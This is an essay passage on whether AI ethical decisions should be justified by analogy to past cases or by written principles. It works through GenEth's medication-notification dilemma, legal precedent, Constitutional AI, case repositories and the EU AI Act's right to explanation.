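The main objection is that any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others. Erin resembles Ivan, who had similar debts and one missed payment, and who defaulted. She also resembles Hugo, who missed a payment but repaid his loan. She may have been born in the same month as a third borrower. Before the lender can say which resemblance matters, it needs a view about whether debts and birth months affect repayment.

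The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin conclude that there is no special form of reasoning by analogy. If the lender can state the principle that makes Ivan the right comparison, that principle justifies the refusal and Ivan only illustrates it. Otherwise, calling Erin "like Ivan" merely reports an impression. H. L. A. Hart had similarly argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that "treat like cases alike" gives no guidance until someone settles which likenesses are relevant.

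Sunstein accepts that an analogy needs a principle but thinks a modest one is enough. Judges can hold that a dangerous refusal justifies an alert without a general theory of when people may override a patient's wishes. This answers the complaint that analogies are mere impressions, but not the claim that it is the principle and not the likeness that justifies the decision, because even a modest principle needs support.

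### How far comparison alone can go

Courts and computer programs can sometimes avoid stating such a principle. The result model of precedent requires only knowing which side each factor favors. The ethicist decided that the robot should notify someone when a refusal would cause harm, even though this went against the patient's autonomy. If the next refusal would cause the same harm and also deprive the patient of a small benefit, the case for notifying is at least as strong, and nobody has to specify how much harm outweighs how much autonomy to reach that conclusion.

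The medication dilemma shows how much such comparisons can settle. Anderson and Anderson's cases use mirrored values, so if notifying satisfies a duty to some degree, not notifying violates it to the same degree. The differences on harm, autonomy and interaction can then only be −2, 0 or 2, and the difference on benefit can only be −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. These values allow 44 distinct dilemmas in which at least one duty favors each action. Anderson and Anderson do not report how many of them the ethicist's verdicts settle, but the published clauses and cases are enough to work it out:

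| How the dilemma comes out | Number |
|---|---|
| The ethicist's four verdicts settle it by comparison alone | 13 |
| Only GenEth's principle settles it | 7 |
| GenEth's principle gives a tie | 24 |

The 13 cases include the ethicist's own four. In one of the seven that need the principle, notifying would prevent harm, but the patient would lose a small benefit. None of the verdicts involved a trade-off between harm and benefit, so the preference for preventing harm comes from how GenEth generalizes.

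Comparison alone therefore settles most of what the principle would settle, which is a good but partial reply to Alexander and Sherwin. It still relies on two assumptions that someone has to make because the cases can't supply them: that benefit always counts in favor of notifying, and that the list of duties leaves out nothing important. These assumptions are much weaker than a full principle, but they can be wrong too.

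### When a factor changes sides

*Moral particularists* deny that factors have fixed directions. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of the view, argues that a feature can count for an action in one situation and against it in another. For example, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but it may be no reason if you find out that they stole the book from a library.

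A care robot could face the same problem. Suppose a resident's illness sometimes makes him suspicious of his medicine. While well, he asks the staff to send for a nurse whenever he refuses it. When he next refuses, GenEth's usual scoring would count his refusal against notifying the nurse, even though he had asked for this. Comparing the case with earlier refusals would therefore support the wrong decision.

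Someone who believes in fixed directions can reply that autonomy still favors the same thing and that the developer scored the case wrongly. Notifying respects this resident's autonomy, so it should get +1 instead of −1. This reply preserves the principle, but the developer then has to make the difficult judgment when scoring the case. Two cases can look identical in GenEth's table because someone has already decided what each refusal meant, and an explanation that cites the table would not show that decision.

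In 2006, Marcello Guarini trained a neural network on cases of killing and letting die to test whether a system could do without principles. The network learned to classify some new cases without stated principles. However, Guarini argued that principles give the best account of how people reclassify a case after deciding that their first verdict was wrong. This matters for explanations because a person who challenges a decision is asking for that kind of revision and needs a reason to offer.

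### Principles that come from cases

People often don't have a principle until they have thought about the cases, though Alexander and Sherwin's objection makes it sound as if the principle comes first and the cases only illustrate it. The American commission eventually published three general principles in the Belmont Report of 1979: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. GenEth's duty to respect autonomy similarly came from the small-benefit case.

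Past cases can also show what a vaguely worded principle requires. An engineers' code may require members to put public safety first, but that wording doesn't settle whether an engineer must report a colleague's unsafe design to the authorities. McLaren recorded which facts an ethics board had linked to each principle in its past decisions. The SIROCCO program predicted the relevant principles and cases better with these links than without them. This is evidence that the board's decisions contained information about the principles that their wording lacked.

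In this picture, cases and principles support each other. A clear verdict can count against a principle that contradicts it, and a well-supported principle can count against a verdict that looks like a mistake. John Rawls called the aim of this mutual adjustment *reflective equilibrium*. But the method gives a definite answer in a new case only if the principles that fit the old cases agree about the new one.

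### Rival principles for the same four cases

The rules and the source cases can disagree in the medication dilemma. Suppose a patient refuses a medicine that would make his debilitating symptoms vanish. Without it, a weaker drug he already takes would leave him only slightly uncomfortable. Notifying rates +2 on benefit and not notifying rates −1, a difference of 3. The difference on autonomy is −2, and harm and interaction are not involved.

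The ethicist's verdicts, at benefit differences of 4 and 2, do not settle this case. The case also falls outside Anderson and Anderson's assumption of mirrored values, under which a benefit difference is always even. They mention dilemmas without this symmetry as future work. The results below are calculated from their clauses, not taken from their papers.

GenEth's benefit clause supports notifying. Swapping the actions changes the differences to −3 on benefit and 2 on autonomy. These values satisfy the clause with four conditions, whose bound on benefit is −3, so the principle also supports not notifying. The result is a tie.

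Moving either bound by one step breaks the tie:

| Bound in the benefit clause | Benefit bound in the clause with four conditions | Verdict on the new case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (GenEth's) | −3 (GenEth's) | Tie |
| 3 | −2 | Notify |
| 4 | −3 | Do not notify |
| 4 | −2 | Supports neither action |

All four principles give the ethicist's verdict in all four training cases. They also agree on every other case with mirrored values, because an even number that is at least 3 is also at least 4, and one that is at least −3 is also at least −2. A test that used only such cases could not distinguish the principles.

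A robot using the second principle in the table would explain its alert by citing the benefit clause and the large-benefit case. A robot using the third would explain its silence by citing the clause with four conditions and the small-benefit case. Both explanations would be faithful and cite real source cases, but they would support opposite actions, so the rule and its cases can't show which robot is right.

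GenEth reaches a tie because it makes its bounds no stricter than the training cases require. That is a reasonable policy for a learning program, but it has nothing to do with medicine or ethics. The direct remedy is to ask the ethicist about the new case. If the ethicist said to notify, the program would have to exclude the swapped case, which it could do by raising the second bound to −2.

The ethicist's reasons might be enough to decide this case without a new verdict. If the reason for notifying in the large-benefit case was that debilitating symptoms would vanish, the same reason applies here. If the reason was how badly the patient would feel without the medicine, it does not apply, because this patient would be only slightly uncomfortable. GenEth's numbers combine these two considerations into a single difference, so they cannot be used to tell them apart.

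Judges face the same problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) discusses the English case *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A mother suffered severe shock when she saw her injured family in hospital about two hours after a road accident. Earlier courts had compensated people who were at the scene or arrived soon afterward. Those decisions fit both a principle that limits compensation to people at or near the scene and one that covers any foreseeable shock. Dworkin held that judges should choose, among the principles that fit, the one that shows the law in its best moral light. In Caputo's account, judges in this position turn to considerations such as justice and policy, so the precedents alone don't justify the choice.

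### Whether a rule's own cases can confirm it

The training cases that GenEth cites in support of a clause are weak evidence that the clause is right, because the principle had to fit those cases, as it did the training questions in the Ethical Turing Test. The large-benefit case supports a bound of 3 and a bound of 4 equally well.

A case that the program has not yet used is a better test. Each of the last three medication cases was such a test when the ethicist entered it, and the principle GenEth held at that moment failed all three:

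| New case | Verdict of the principle so far | Ethicist's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Small-benefit | Tie | Do not notify |
| Large-benefit | Do not notify | Notify |
| No-response | Do not notify | Notify |

This record counts against the principle less than it seems to, because GenEth deliberately prompts for cases that its current principle might get wrong, and the ethicist supplied them one at a time to teach it. Still, a list of supporting cases would show the final principle matching all four verdicts and leave out the failures. A developer who wanted to justify the principle could record its verdict on each new case before adding that case to the training set.

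The training cases provide some support. If someone asks why a large benefit should ever outweigh a refusal, the large-benefit case is a relevant answer, because an ethicist considered that situation and judged that it does. The case justifies the verdict in that situation and in any situation at least as strong. It can't confirm the exact bound, which decides cases like the patient with the weaker drug.

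### Who decided the cases

Even a perfect match with a past case justifies a decision only if the past verdict deserves to be followed. In law, a precedent has authority partly because of who decided it. Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah's view that a system of precedent sometimes makes judges follow decisions they disagree with. They may have good reasons to do so, because people have planned their lives around the earlier ruling or because a higher court made it.

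Anderson and Anderson want their cases to instead have the authority of a consensus among ethicists. An ethicist's verdict is more like expert advice than a court order, so it should be abandoned if it turns out to be mistaken. The four medication verdicts came from a dialogue with only one ethicist, although other ethicists later agreed with most of the system's choices.

A consensus of competent people can be wrong. In 1961, Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In a similar survey that Dennis Novack and colleagues published in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. A robot that learned from the doctors of 1961 could have cited many matching cases for keeping a diagnosis secret. If an explanation gives the date and origin of its cases, the reader can at least ask whether opinion has changed since.

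The lender's files have neither kind of authority. Ivan's record shows that he defaulted, but nobody judged that people like him should be refused. His single default is very weak evidence about risk. To show the risk, the lender should report how many similar borrowers defaulted and how many repaid. Some of the people Binns and colleagues interviewed wanted something close to this. Even a reliable default rate would not settle whether it is fair to refuse Erin because of what other people did.

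If the files instead record past approvals and refusals, somebody did make a decision each time, but perhaps not a good one. A model that learns from these decisions can be consistent with them and repeat their injustice. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe a risk model that the Dutch tax authorities used to look for childcare benefit fraud. The model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities demanded repayment from families who had done nothing wrong. Showing that one family's file resembled others the model had flagged would not have justified the demand.

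### Case repositories and written principles

AI developers face a version of this debate when they decide how to teach a model to behave. One approach is *Constitutional AI*, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. Anthropic drew some of the principles for its Claude models from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Another approach is to build a *case repository*, a collection of situations with people's judgments about what the AI should do in each.

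Feng and colleagues proposed such a repository in 2023. They would start with questions people might ask an AI, such as requests for legal advice, and have experts identify the details that matter. A language model would then vary those details to create new cases, and members of the public would judge them. The judgments could serve as precedents for the AI. Varying one detail at a time should also help show where verdicts change, which was unclear from the four medication cases.

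Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, written in the spring of 2024 and posted in May 2026, connects the two approaches to theories of law. It links Constitutional AI with Dworkin, who thought judges should interpret the law through its underlying principles, and links case-based methods with Sunstein's account of analogy. It argues for combining rules and cases in a more sophisticated way than developers have so far. Caputo has since begun working with the University of Washington researchers who developed the case-based methods, and so has a stake in the subject.

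The best argument for using cases is that nobody can write adequate principles in advance. Caputo cites Hart's two reasons for this, which are that lawmakers don't know what situations will arise and haven't settled what they would want in them. A repository of cases can grow as new situations appear. But the medication dilemma suggests that neither principles nor cases are enough alone. A written instruction to respect autonomy unless the benefit is large doesn't settle whether the patient with the weaker drug stands to gain a large benefit, and neither do the four cases.

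Caputo also compares precedent with training data, since both use the past to guide new decisions. The comparison is useful, but a judge who departs from a precedent has to distinguish or overrule it, and usually gives reasons that later courts can examine. A training case only adjusts a model's weights, and the model can depart from it without anyone noticing. Developers who want cases to bind a model as precedents bind judges would need to keep the cases available when the model decides and check its answers against them. Storing the reasons for each verdict would also help, as it would for the patient with the weaker drug.

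### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, applies when all of these conditions hold:

- An organization made the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The article excludes systems for critical infrastructure.
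- The decision has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organization must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article doesn't mention learned rules or source cases, and it doesn't require the organization to show that the decision was right. A lender could probably comply by explaining that its model rated Erin a high risk because of a missed payment and that a loan officer followed the rating.

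It seems that no one can use this right yet, although Article 86, like most of the Act, has applied since August 2, 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no separate date for the article. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until December 2, 2027. Until then, it seems that no system legally counts as high-risk, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. Slides about the proposed amendment on the Council of the EU's website give the same answer to a question about the article.

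Some systems may be exempt from the duty for longer. Under the amended Act, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterward. Later copies of the same model also count as already on the market. If Erin's lender uses an older model and doesn't significantly change its design, the lender may never owe her an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

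In the meantime, she may have a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, if the lender made its decision automatically. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organization, describes an EU Court of Justice ruling in a case involving the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An algorithm had rated a woman who wanted a phone contract as financially unreliable. The court held that the woman was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced the rating.

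Because the court's test includes the word "actually", an explanation based on the lender's surrogate would probably fail it, however well the surrogate matched the network's other decisions. The surrogate attributed the decision to Erin's debts instead of her missed payment. Citing Ivan as a precedent would probably fail too if the network never used the comparison.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it should matter most when a person makes the final decision with an AI system's help. According to an article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, Article 86 may have limited practical effect because of this restriction and because it covers only high-risk systems.

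BEUC wants official guidelines to interpret the right broadly. It argues that an explanation should give people enough information to recognize a violation of their rights, such as the use of biased data, and complain to a regulator. Article 86 does not state this. If regulators adopted the proposal, a lender might have to describe the past cases its model learned from as well as the reason for the refusal, because Erin could not detect bias in records she knew nothing about.
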